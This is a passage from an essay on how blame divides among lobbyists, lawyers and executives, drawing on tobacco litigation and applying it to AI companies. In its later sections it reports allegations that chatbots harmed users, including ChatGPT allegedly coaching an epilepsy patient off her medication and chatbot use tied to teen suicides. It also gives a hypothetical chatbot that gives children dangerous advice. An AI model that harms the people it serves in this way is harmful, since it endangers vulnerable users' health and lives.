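Casper and colleagues see a closer resemblance to tobacco in the debate over regulation. They describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which an industry casts doubt on a risk and then insists that there is too little evidence to act. They present three very similar quotations without labels and invite readers to guess the source of each. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, and another from Fred Singer, who argued in 1990 against drastic action on climate change. The third comes from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California bill on AI safety.

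But similar wording does not show similar motives. By 1965 the evidence that cigarettes cause cancer was very strong, so asking for more was a way of ignoring the evidence that already existed. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI catastrophe, and an honest sceptic would naturally ask for it. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who wants evidence-based AI policy as one bloc. They object specifically to an article by seventeen researchers that called for a high standard of evidence before governments commit to strong policies. Five of the seventeen, including Meta's vice president of AI research and founders of several AI companies, had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties don't refute the article, but readers needed to know about them.

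Most usefully, they distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how developers do it. Banning the release of a certain model is substantive regulation, while requiring developers to register large models, assess their risks or report incidents is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a bad reason to postpone reporting rules, because those rules would produce the missing evidence.

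This suggests a way to judge lobbyists without knowing their motives. A lobbyist who says the evidence is too weak for a ban is probably arguing in good faith if they also support rules that would improve the evidence. If they fight reporting rules as well, they are behaving more like the Tobacco Institute. The test is imperfect because someone could oppose a badly written reporting rule in good faith, since it can be expensive or expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that reporting duties are usually much less burdensome than bans, and that the big labs have already promised to do some of the same things voluntarily.

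The labs have lobbied both for and against regulation. In 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. That year OpenAI also asked the White House to shield AI companies from the growing number of state laws. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, Amodei publicly opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Anthropic supported a California law, passed in September 2025, that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a campaign group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

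Altman may have changed his mind, and a lab can believe in a danger while thinking that a particular bill would do nothing about it. A lobbyist deserves no blame for making that argument. But suppose a lab's chief executive tells television audiences that AI might kill everyone, and its lobbyist then tells a committee that such risks are too hypothetical to justify a reporting rule. The lobbyist would be asking legislators to dismiss a danger that his own employer claims to believe in. He would be in much the same position as a Global Climate Coalition lobbyist who had read the draft paper.

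## Lawyers: the professional role as a defence

Of all professions, lawyers have the strongest case that their job excuses them from ordinary blame. A lawyer who defends a cigarette company she privately thinks guilty can say that her profession requires her to argue its best case, and that courts would work worse if she refused. By contrast, few people would say that a lobbyist's job makes it right for him to mislead a committee, even if he may escape punishment for it.

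### Wasserstrom on what a role permits

Richard Wasserstrom, an American philosopher and lawyer, gave the classic account of this idea in *Lawyers as Professionals*, a 1975 essay he wrote soon after Watergate. John Dean, President Nixon's former counsel, had listed people who might face charges over the scandal and noticed how many were lawyers.

Role-differentiated morality is the view that a role can permit or require acts that would be wrong for a person outside it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare include two of Wasserstrom's examples from outside the law. Parents may put their own children ahead of needier ones, and scientists may extend human knowledge without considering what people will do with it. (Heather Douglas would reject the claim about scientists.)

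Lawyers go further in setting aside moral objections. Suppose a client wants to disinherit her children because they opposed the Vietnam War. A friend might try to talk her out of it, but her lawyer normally just drafts the will. In *Roles and Moral Irrelevance*, Lee quotes Wasserstrom's phrase for this attitude, the lawyer's "required indifference" to ends and consequences that would otherwise matter morally.

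Wasserstrom was uneasy about using the professional role as a defence. Doctors, like lawyers, help people without asking whether they deserve it, but curing disease is good in itself. In passages collected in *Lawyer Distinguished From Other Professionals*, he denied that winning every lawsuit is comparably good. He added that lawyers, unlike doctors, spend their working lives asserting things and trying to make others believe them. He accepted the role most readily for criminal defence and thought that elsewhere it made lawyers' moral lives too simple.

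### The adversary system and Luban's reply

The usual defence of the lawyer's role relies on the adversary system, in which two opposing sides argue before a neutral judge or jury. It has four steps:

1. Courts reach fairer results when each side presents its strongest case.
2. A side's strongest case comes from a lawyer who tries to win and leaves it to the court to decide who deserves to.
3. Lawyers therefore need a role in which they do everything lawful for the client, including things that would be wrong in private life.
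4. People who do only what a justified role requires are not to blame for the results.

A contributor to AskPhilosophers compares this to football, where the best match comes from players trying to win rather than trying to make the match exciting. But football teams have equal numbers, while the two sides in a lawsuit can have unequal money. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds boasted in 1988 that the company won lawsuits brought by smokers by making the other side spend all of its money. The first step is doubtful when one side can exhaust the other's money. The same contributor points out that a lawyer's tactics can also hurt innocent third parties, who have no lawyer representing them in the case.

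David Luban, a legal philosopher at Georgetown University, focuses on the fourth step. *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) describes the excuse as a chain in which the lawyer justifies the act by a duty, the duty by the role, and the role by the institution that needs it. The excuse is therefore only as good as the institution, and Luban thinks the justification for the adversary system is rather weak. Nobody has shown that it finds the truth better than the German system, in which judges do most of the questioning. The best argument for keeping it is that it does about as well as the alternatives and would be disruptive to replace. That argument may excuse a lawyer for small wrongs, but not for serious harm to other people.

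He makes an exception for criminal defence, because an accused person faces a state that can imprison him and needs someone wholly on his side. A cigarette company that a widow sues for damages is in nearly the opposite position.

A Minnesota case shows how much a lawyer's professional role can be used to excuse. David Spaulding was hurt in a car crash in 1956 and sued. The defendants' doctor found a dangerous swelling in his main artery, which his own doctors had missed. The defence lawyers settled the claim without telling him, and he learned of the swelling only from a later examination. The state's supreme court let him reopen the settlement in 1962, but accepted that the lawyers probably had no duty to warn him. It's hard to believe that any system of justice needs lawyers to hide a dangerous condition from the person who has it.

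One could object that if lawyers acted on their own moral views, unpopular clients would get worse help than the law entitles them to. W. Bradley Wendel argues in *Lawyers and Fidelity to Law* (2010) that lawyers should be loyal to the client's legal rights, because law is how people who disagree live together. This is a good reason to defend a cigarette company vigorously, but not to help it deceive the court, because nobody has a legal right to do that.

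### The executioner of Paris

In *Professional Detachment* (1995), Arthur Applbaum, who taught ethics at Harvard's school of government, tests the professional role as a defence using the case of Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris. Sanson worked for Louis XVI, guillotined him in 1793, and then executed the successive enemies of the revolutionary governments.

Applbaum imagines the executioner Sanson answering a critic with arguments that lawyers use. Sanson says that his post requires skill and impartiality. He argues that a court's verdict would be worth nothing if executioners decided for themselves who was guilty, and that someone clumsier would replace him if he resigned. He also says that his work is execution, not murder.

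Applbaum does not accept that a role can create moral permission in this way. Calling the act an execution doesn't change the fact that Sanson kills a man, and the man is owed a reason that justifies killing him. The same applies to a lawyer who tries to make a jury believe something she thinks is false. Both "zealous advocacy" and "trying to mislead people" accurately describe what she is doing. One question in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 26* is whether someone who thinks a profession is justified must also approve of everything its rules recommend. Sanson's career under the Terror suggests not, since he followed the rules of his post while the tribunals sentenced people to death for their politics.

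Sanson's defence has some merit. People who accept capital punishment will think that an executioner, but not a passer-by, may kill a murderer whom a fair court has condemned. But this depends on the court being fair, so an executioner who had forged the evidence could not reasonably use the verdict as his excuse. Several of the tobacco industry's lawyers were in a similar position.

### United States v. Philip Morris

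On 22 September 1999 the US government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two trade organisations, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute (Clear The Air). It sued under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress passed in 1970 mainly to fight organised crime. RICO forbids running an enterprise through a pattern of crimes such as mail and wire fraud, or conspiring to do so. It allows both prosecutions and civil suits, and this suit was civil, so nobody risked prison. *A Judge Accepts a Claim Paralleling the Mafia and the Tobacco Industry* (Sebok, 2006) notes that the government's theory sounded strange and that the judge basically accepted it.

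The companies wanted a jury, but Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2002 that she would decide the facts herself, according to the Department of Justice. In her opinion of August 2006, which runs to nearly 1,700 pages, she found that the defendants had formed an enterprise to deceive the public, had violated RICO and conspired to violate it, and would probably do so again unless she stopped them. She found that they had deceived the public about disease, nicotine and light cigarettes, and had denied marketing to teenagers while relying on them as "replacement smokers". Discover's *Seven Days to Go* reproduces passages that include this phrase.

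The remedies were very limited compared with the findings. The government had sought $280 billion of the companies' profits, but in 2005 an appeals court refused. It held that in such a suit RICO lets a judge only prevent and restrain future violations, which taking past profits does not do. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports that Kessler felt bound by that ruling to reject other measures too, including a national programme to help smokers quit.

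She instead ordered the companies to publish corrections, stop using words such as "light" and "low tar", and pay the government's legal costs. Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA* adds that they had to give the government marketing data for ten years and keep their litigation documents public for fifteen. The appeals court upheld most of this in 2009. It ordered the two trade bodies dismissed because they no longer operated and so could not commit future fraud, and it sent a few issues back to Kessler, including the corrections on shop counters. The corrections in newspapers and on television did not run until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

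### What Kessler wrote about the lawyers

Near the start of her opinion Kessler added a passage on lawyers, who she said had played "an absolutely central role" in creating the enterprise and carrying out its frauds. By her account, they:

- devised national and international strategy
- told scientists what research to do and what to avoid
- vetted scientific papers and publicity material
- found friendly expert witnesses, paid them, and often hid the connection
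- devised policies for destroying documents and claimed legal privilege without good grounds

She called it a sad chapter in the history of an honourable profession.

Little on that list is courtroom advocacy. Choosing a laboratory's experiments is a research director's job, and checking a press release for dangerous admissions is close to a publicist's. The adversary system does not need lawyers to do either, so lawyers who did should get about as much blame as a scientist or publicist who did the same things with the same knowledge. On Lepora and Goodin's account, those who designed the strategy were probably co-principals.

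But Kessler held no lawyer liable, because every defendant was an organisation. Her passage is good evidence of what the profession did for the industry, but some of the lawyers may have known little beyond their own cases. *Crimes of Law*, an article in the *Harvard International Law Journal*, argues more generally that the profession's special principles make its members hard to hold to account. Confidentiality is the most important of those principles here.

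### How the crime-fraud exception opened tobacco files

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential legal advice out of court. People speak more frankly to a lawyer who cannot be made to repeat what they say, and a lawyer who knows the facts can stop them from breaking the law. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* quotes a remark attributed to Elihu Root, an American statesman and lawyer, that half of a decent lawyer's practice is telling would-be clients that they are "damned fools and should stop".

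Under the crime-fraud exception, attorney-client privilege is lost when a client uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. The party seeking the documents doesn't have to prove the fraud. In the District of Columbia, it must show probable cause that the client consulted the lawyer for that purpose and misused the lawyer's services. A judge often reads the documents privately before deciding. Because the exception depends on the client's purpose, it can apply even when the client has fooled the lawyer, so a ruling that it applies is weak evidence of how much the lawyer is to blame.

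Tobacco companies had a strong interest in privilege because, if lawyers commissioned a study, the company could claim that the results were legal work and keep them secret. In 1992 Judge H. Lee Sarokin, in New Jersey, read some of the files on the Council for Tobacco Research's special projects and ordered their release under the crime-fraud exception. An appeals court overturned his order on procedural grounds and took him off the case because his strong language about the industry made him look biased.

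Minnesota had more success in its suit against the industry. In 1998 a judge ordered the companies to hand over about 39,000 documents that they had claimed were privileged, after a court official had reviewed samples. The Supreme Court declined to intervene. Many of the documents became public that spring, and Kessler's court later had far more evidence of the lawyers' conduct than any smoker's lawyer had in the 1980s.

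### Defending, advising and running the scheme

In 2026 the Ontario Court of Appeal set out the limits of the exception in Canada, according to a summary in Mondaq's *Commercial Litigation Insights*. A client keeps the privilege if he asks in good faith whether a plan is legal or discusses what he has already done. He loses it if he uses the lawyer to further conduct that he knows, or ought to know, is unlawful. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) drew a similar line in a suit by authors who accuse Meta of using pirated books to train its AI models. It refused to apply the exception to a document created after the alleged crime was over.

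A lawyer who defends a cigarette company over deceptive advertisements it ran twenty years ago can't make the deception worse. She may help the company avoid paying, but the other side also has a lawyer, and a judge decides. Her role is a good excuse as long as she doesn't mislead the court.

A lawyer who tells a tobacco company that a planned slogan would be fraudulent and should be dropped is giving the kind of advice that legal privilege exists to encourage. If he instead explains how to word the slogan so that smokers still believe it but nobody can prove intent, he contributes to the deception. The adversary system does not excuse him, because no opposing lawyer or judge is present to challenge his advice on future advertisements. The American Bar Association's model rules also forbid lawyers to help with conduct they know to be fraudulent. A lawyer who chooses the slogans himself, or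 decides which studies the laboratory may run, is helping to run the scheme.

Tobacco lawyers could reply that all of this was defence, because smokers were always suing and any study might become evidence. That is partly true, but by the same reasoning everything a frequently sued company does would count as legal work, and the most harmful companies would get the broadest protection.

### Law firms that serve oil companies

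In January 2020, Harvard law students interrupted a recruiting event held by Paul, Weiss, a large New York firm, to demand that it drop ExxonMobil as a client. Weeks earlier, the firm had helped ExxonMobil win a trial in which New York accused it of misleading investors about the costs of climate regulation. In Britain, more than 120 lawyers declared in 2023 that they would not work on new fossil fuel projects. This conflicted with the cab-rank rule, which generally requires barristers to accept any suitable case they are offered.

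People who favour shunning such firms can say that ExxonMobil has no right to the law firm it prefers. It will always find good lawyers, so a refusal doesn't deny it a fair trial. Much of the work is also done outside court. A firm that arranges the loans for a new gas pipeline is helping to get it built, and nobody in the negotiations represents the people the emissions will harm.

The argument against shunning a company is that it works only if most lawyers join in, and then the company might have no adequate defence. The company may also be innocent of the accusations, as a New York judge found ExxonMobil to be, though he said he was not absolving it of its contribution to climate change. Shunning is also easy to turn against other clients. In 2025 President Trump issued orders punishing several law firms, partly over their lawyers' past work. Paul, Weiss got its order lifted after promising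 $40 million of free legal work for causes that it and the administration both supported.

That last point is weaker than it looks, because a student turning down a job is very different from a president barring a firm's lawyers from federal buildings. But the case for shunning lawyers is much stronger when they arrange pipeline finance than when they defend a company in court. A lawyer defending Exxon in Boulder's climate suit must answer to a judge and face opposing counsel. Someone could reasonably refuse to join a firm because of its deals without thinking badly of its trial lawyers or its divorce lawyers.

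### Meta's lawyers and the research on young users

The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 under its consumer protection law over harm to young users. The privilege dispute that followed is the closest a technology company has come to the tobacco rulings, though it concerns social media, not AI. On 23 October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams applied the crime-fraud exception to four documents from 2022 and 2023 in which Meta's researchers told one another what the company's lawyers had advised.

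According to the D.C. Superior Court, Meta's lawyers wanted researchers to remove findings that showed the company knew about teenagers' vulnerability, because government investigators could use them. They also tried to block or redesign mental health research because of the litigation risk, when Meta was already facing lawsuits on the subject. Judge Williams rejected the District's argument that Meta had waived privilege through its public statements, but found probable cause that it had used its lawyers to obscure its liability. She said in a footnote that she was not deciding whether it had done so. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reports that Meta called the discussions "routine, appropriate".

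In January 2026 Williams refused to reconsider, saying that Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the documents (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). Within ten days two judges in California had looked at the same four documents and disagreed with her. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, 2026), which supports Meta, quotes both rulings. The federal judge, who had employees' sworn statements that Williams had declined to consider, found no sign that anyone had destroyed the research. The versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The state judge held that lawyers may advise a company on what to research and whether to publish, so long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

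The business groups have a fair point that Williams's reasoning could apply to almost any advice that makes a company harder to sue. Lawyers should be free to tell an engineer not to write "this is negligence" in an email when he is only guessing. The state judge's rule, though, would also protect a lawyer who tells a company never to study a danger. That may be the right rule for privilege, but the lawyer would still share the moral blame for the company's ignorance.

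The District's appeals court turned down Meta's challenge in July 2026. It said it could step in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" Williams's conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). The order therefore stands, but the appeals court did not say that she was right. In August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle with 47 states, according to the Associated Press' *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction* (2026). The District will receive at least $90 million, according to a statement by its attorney general reprinted in Prince Of Petworth's *In Largest Big Tech Settlement Ever* (2026). The District's suit is therefore unlikely to produce a verdict on whether the lawyers helped with a fraud.

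School districts and individuals are still suing Meta in federal court. *Meta To Rereview MDL Privilege Claims Under Special Master* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in October Meta agreed to a new review of documents it had withheld as privileged, after the judge criticised its claims and refused to let it use an AI tool for the review. In November the plaintiffs asked for sanctions, saying Meta itself had concluded that about 93% of the documents reviewed so far had been wrongly withheld or redacted (Infobae, *Demandantes piden sancionar a Meta por usar el secreto legal*, 2026). They also cited caps made for an Instagram team with an abbreviation for attorney-client privilege on them. Meta called the motion a litigation tactic and has said that the released files are a small fraction of the more than 2.4 million it handed over.

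After Babel's *Meta's Legal Team Abandoned Its Ethical Duties* compares Meta's lawyers with the tobacco industry's, and contrasts both with John Adams, who defended British soldiers after the Boston Massacre. The comparison raises a reasonable concern, but the essay treats disputed allegations as settled. Kessler had a full trial and decades of files, while Williams had four documents and applied a lower standard of proof. Lawyers can also claim too much privilege out of haste or excessive caution, although 93% would be unusually high for either cause.

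### OpenAI's exit agreements

Lawyers can also help hide a danger by drafting contracts. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company and not to reveal that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign although he believed refusing would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

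Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Within days the company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. It also let Kokotajlo keep his shares.

American companies often pay departing staff extra to promise not to criticise them, and a lawyer who drafts such a clause is doing ordinary work. OpenAI's version was worse because it threatened to take away pay that people had already earned, and because its secrecy kept the public from knowing that former staff might not be free to speak. Philip Morris had also used a confidentiality agreement to keep Victor DeNoble quiet about nicotine. It isn't publicly clear which lawyers drafted OpenAI's terms or what they advised, so we can't say how much of the blame is theirs. But there was no judge, and many of the employees probably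 had no lawyer, so the adversary system would not excuse the lawyers responsible.

Legislators have since added some protection. The California law of September 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety plans also forbids them to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or a manager. Nor can they use contracts to prevent such reports, and they must provide an anonymous way to report internally. In the European Union, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

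The Californian protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and it does not cover going to a newspaper, which is what OpenAI's agreements mainly discouraged. It would usually not cover a lab's own lawyer, who would have to rely on an American Bar Association model rule that lets lawyers break a confidence to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". That rule would probably cover a lawyer who learned that a client was poisoning a town's water, but a lawyer who had only read her company's forecasts of an AI catastrophe would find it much harder to call the deaths reasonably certain.

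## Executives and subordinates: how rank affects blame

Rank affects blame separately from the kind of work a person does. A company's general counsel and its newest lawyer are both lawyers, but if the company is hiding a danger, the general counsel can usually do far more about it. The same is true of a research director and a laboratory assistant.

Suppose testers at an AI lab find that its chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations with children. A product manager knows that children have a million conversations with it every day. The testers and the manager have never met, so none of them knows that the chatbot gives children dangerous advice about a hundred times a day. The chief executive can question them all and withdraw the chatbot the same afternoon. She also has a duty to ask, because nobody below her is well placed to put the two facts together.

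Without a duty to ask, senior people could use their rank as an excuse, since they often know less detail than their staff. The court acquitted Heckler and Koch's managing directors because it was not satisfied that they knew about the false certificates. In Hamburg, Drosihn's lack of power over sales was enough to acquit him, whatever he knew. If blame always required both knowledge and control, a company could protect everyone by leaving the knowledge with subordinates and the control with executives. Lepora and Goodin close this gap by treating culpable ignorance as knowledge. An executive's ignorance is more often culpable because she has more ways to find out.

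### The problem of many hands

In the chatbot example, the testers and the product manager each did their own jobs properly. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about government officials. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes the business version, in which a company causes a bad outcome but no individual is clearly responsible because so many people were involved.

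Thompson preferred to look at what each person contributed and what excuse each had, even if this is laborious. He rejected the easy answer of blaming whoever is at the top, which is unfair when subordinates have hidden things from them. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, which is easy too but treats the people who objected the same as the people who overruled them.

The problem is real when a harm results from many small, honest mistakes, but less serious when somebody could have organized the work better. A manager who set up the lab so that testers never speak to product managers is to blame for that arrangement, and so is one who inherited it, saw the risk and left it alone. Executives design the reporting lines, so they have less right than anyone else to complain that information didn't reach them.

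### Seven chief executives and one guilty plea

On 14 April 1994 the chief executives of seven American tobacco companies testified under oath to a committee of the House of Representatives. When asked, each said he believed that nicotine was not addictive. One was Thomas Sandefur of Brown & Williamson. The company's general counsel had written in 1963 that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

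The Justice Department investigated whether the executives had committed perjury, which requires saying under oath something one does not believe. The executives had testified about their beliefs, so prosecutors would have had to prove what each man believed. Company memos could show what the company knew, but not that a particular chief executive had read and accepted them. The department ended its criminal investigation in 1999 without charging any of the seven, and turned to the civil case that led to the 2006 judgment against the companies.

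The investigation did produce one conviction, but it was of a supplier, for an offence unrelated to deceiving smokers. DNA Plant Technology, a Californian biotechnology firm, had worked with Brown & Williamson on Y-1, a tobacco plant with about twice the usual amount of nicotine. In January 1998 the firm pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, conspiring to export tobacco seed without the permit then required. Prosecutors did not charge Brown & Williamson.

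Saying "I believe" gave the executives a good defence to perjury but a poor moral one, because each of them could have asked his own scientists and lawyers before testifying. An executive who sincerely believed that nicotine was not addictive had probably taken care not to learn otherwise.

The companies paid in civil suits. The US health department's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation* describes a class action by Florida smokers in which a jury found that manufacturers had committed fraud and conspired to conceal the effects of smoking. The jury awarded $145 billion in punitive damages. Florida's Supreme Court threw out that award but let smokers rely on the jury's findings in their own suits, and they won 71 of the 105 trials held between 2009 and 2013. Such costs ultimately fall on shareholders, including people who bought their shares long after the executives had retired.

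### Convicting the manager who could have stopped it

Executives escape blame less easily under American food and drug law. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 874 shops and about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the FDA warned him about conditions in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors then found evidence of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and the agency wrote to him again. When the inspectors returned in March 1972, conditions had improved, but rodents were still contaminating the food.

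Park said that he had delegated sanitation to dependable subordinates and could not have done anything more constructive. A jury convicted him anyway, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts. In *United States v. Park* (1975) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors must show that a manager's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation. They need not prove that he took part in it or knew about it. He can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent or correct it.

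The doctrine covers food and drugs because shoppers can't inspect a warehouse or test a pill. The Court had explained in 1943 that Congress preferred to put the risk on people who can at least find out about the danger than on a public that is helpless against it. Courts have also accepted the rule because the penalties were usually small. That justification is weaker now that judges sometimes impose prison sentences. The father and son who owned an Iowa egg business each received three months after a salmonella outbreak in 2010, although prosecutors had not shown that they knew their eggs were contaminated.

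The doctrine is too blunt a guide to blame because it treats a careful but unlucky manager much like a lazy one. Park's own case was easier to judge. Delegating to someone dependable is reasonable, but after two warnings he had good reason to doubt that it was working.

Prosecutors could not have used the doctrine against the seven tobacco executives in 1994, because cigarettes did not clearly come under the food and drug law until Congress gave the FDA power over them in 2009. They did use it in 2007 against three senior people at Purdue Pharma, including its top lawyer, over the company's false claims that its painkiller OxyContin was less addictive than similar drugs. The three pleaded guilty to misdemeanours without having to admit that they had known the claims were false. They avoided prison but paid $34.5 million between them.

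The United States has no comparable statute for general-purpose AI models. To pass one, Congress would have to define a violation, which is much harder for a model's behaviour than for rats in a warehouse. A duty to run certain tests before release, or to report certain incidents, might be clear enough.

### Suing the directors of oil companies

In February 2023 ClientEarth, an environmental law charity that owned 27 Shell shares, sued eleven Shell directors in London. It brought a derivative claim, in which a shareholder sues on a company's behalf over a wrong done to it. ClientEarth argued that the directors' climate strategy was inadequate and exposed Shell to financial loss. In May a High Court judge refused to let the case continue, and in July, after a hearing, he refused again. He held that directors have to balance many considerations that courts are poorly placed to judge, and he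 doubted that ClientEarth was acting for Shell's shareholders as a whole. Later that year the Court of Appeal refused ClientEarth permission to appeal.

The result is little help in judging whether Shell's directors deserve blame for climate change, because the claim was about harm to Shell. A family whose house has flooded is complaining about harm to themselves, and the directors cannot answer that complaint by pointing to their duties to shareholders.

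A French case came closer to that complaint. In May 2024 three campaign groups and eight people affected by extreme weather filed a criminal complaint in Paris against TotalEnergies' directors, including its chief executive, Patrick Pouyanné, and against some of its largest shareholders. The alleged offences included involuntary manslaughter and deliberately endangering lives. Prosecutors dropped the complaint early in 2025, although French law allows complainants to take such a case to an investigating judge.

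A manslaughter charge would require prosecutors to connect particular directors' decisions to particular deaths, which is hard when a flood has many causes besides one company's oil. A board also has a many-hands problem, since a director can say that the motion would have passed without her vote. On Lepora and Goodin's account this is a weak excuse, because her vote might have been decisive. But they are grading contributions, and a criminal court would need firmer proof than the possibility that her vote mattered.

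### Lawsuits that name people at AI companies

People who sue over chatbots have often named individuals as well as companies. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI chatbot service, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had designed the product as well as run the business, so they could not easily claim that the engineers had kept information from them.

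In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the court treated the chatbot as a product because her claims concerned particular design features. In January 2026 the companies and the founders agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided how much the founders were to blame.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their law firm, Edelson PC, also lists as defendants ten unidentified employees and ten unidentified investors. It alleges that the employees, described as "executives, officers, managers, and engineers", took part in, directed or authorised decisions to cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It also accuses them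 of overriding recommendations to delay the launch, or of putting features that hold users' attention ahead of suicide prevention.

A chief executive can be personally liable for wrongs he directs, but not for everything his company does. The Raines therefore allege that Altman himself sped up the launch and bypassed safety procedures. The accusation against the employees also depends on what they did. An engineer who only ran a shortened test on a manager's orders is much less to blame than the manager who shortened it, though the complaint's wording could cover both.

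OpenAI denies responsibility and, in a response quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of ChatGPT. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped the Raines' suit with eleven others on 3 February and paused all twelve until a judge was assigned to the group.

The Florida Attorney General (2026) also named Altman in a later complaint, filed in June. In late October the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued him and OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided her off the medication that controlled her seizures. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers point out that in OpenAI's published rulebook for its models, refusing to reproduce copyrighted text is a firm rule,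 while the guidance against regulated medical advice has less weight. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model. If the parents are right, most of the blame belongs to whoever set those priorities, and a junior engineer who trained the model to follow the rulebook deserves little.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school, five of them children. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence and shut it down, but did not tell the police. The shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack.

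Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April, and people who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints in September. According to WXXI News' *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), they allege that the company's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the Canadian police. The September plaintiffs say that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators with Altman's approval. They make this claim "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but do not claim direct knowledge. Chris Lehane, who leads the global affairs team, is not a defendant.

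Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no part. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Sued by Families of Canada Shooting Victims*, the company says it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for going to the police. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

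The News International reported on 22 September that British Columbia's government had also sued OpenAI and Altman (*OpenAI, Sam Altman sued over Tumbler Ridge school shooting*, 2026). The government claims that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. This claim relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to a Bot Mutiny blog post summarising a report in *The Guardian* (*British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). No court has yet tested these accounts.

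If the plaintiffs are right, blame divides unusually clearly by rank. By their account, the investigators recognized the danger and told executives, who had the same information and more power to act but chose not to tell the police. The investigators could still have called the police themselves, and De George's conditions for going outside the company would arguably have permitted it. But the executives would deserve far more blame, especially if they were protecting the company's image.

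On Kwon's account, the decision was a difficult judgement about how imminent the threat was. If so, it could still have been negligent, but it would be much less shameful than putting publicity before children's lives. A service with hundreds of millions of users will flag many people who never hurt anyone, and reporting them all would send the police to their homes. Senior managers would still answer for where they set the threshold for reporting. A court could learn a lot from how OpenAI handled similar accounts, and from any messages in which the decision-makers gave their reasons.

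### Treating a poor safety culture as recklessness

Sometimes a company was careless throughout, and no executive overruled anyone. British criminal law has traditionally looked for a senior person who represents the company's "controlling mind and will", and if no such person was reckless, the company may escape liability. Krook proposes borrowing an Australian approach called systems intentionality, under which a court can infer a company's state of mind from its policies and practices. An AI company with a poor safety culture, few standards and no proper process for testing its products would then count as reckless, even if no individual was.

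Krook's proposal would suit the chatbot company whose testers never meet its product managers. But "poor safety culture" could describe almost any company after an accident, so a court would need a firmer standard, such as whether the company followed its industry's usual testing practices. The proposal would also punish the company but nobody who worked there. Critics of the tobacco cases may think this has happened too often already, but the proposal would not prevent a separate case against an executive who knew the testing was inadequate.

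### Vardi on the questions workers avoid

*I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, by the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, puts more of the responsibility on ordinary employees. Vardi had argued in 2019 that the remedy for offensive business models was regulation, not outrage about ethics. In the later column he still wants regulation but thinks computing has an ethics crisis too. He says most people would agree that working for a big tobacco company is unethical, and that employees of big technology companies should ask whether their own employers serve the public good. His answer is "It depends", but most of these employees do not seem to him to be asking.

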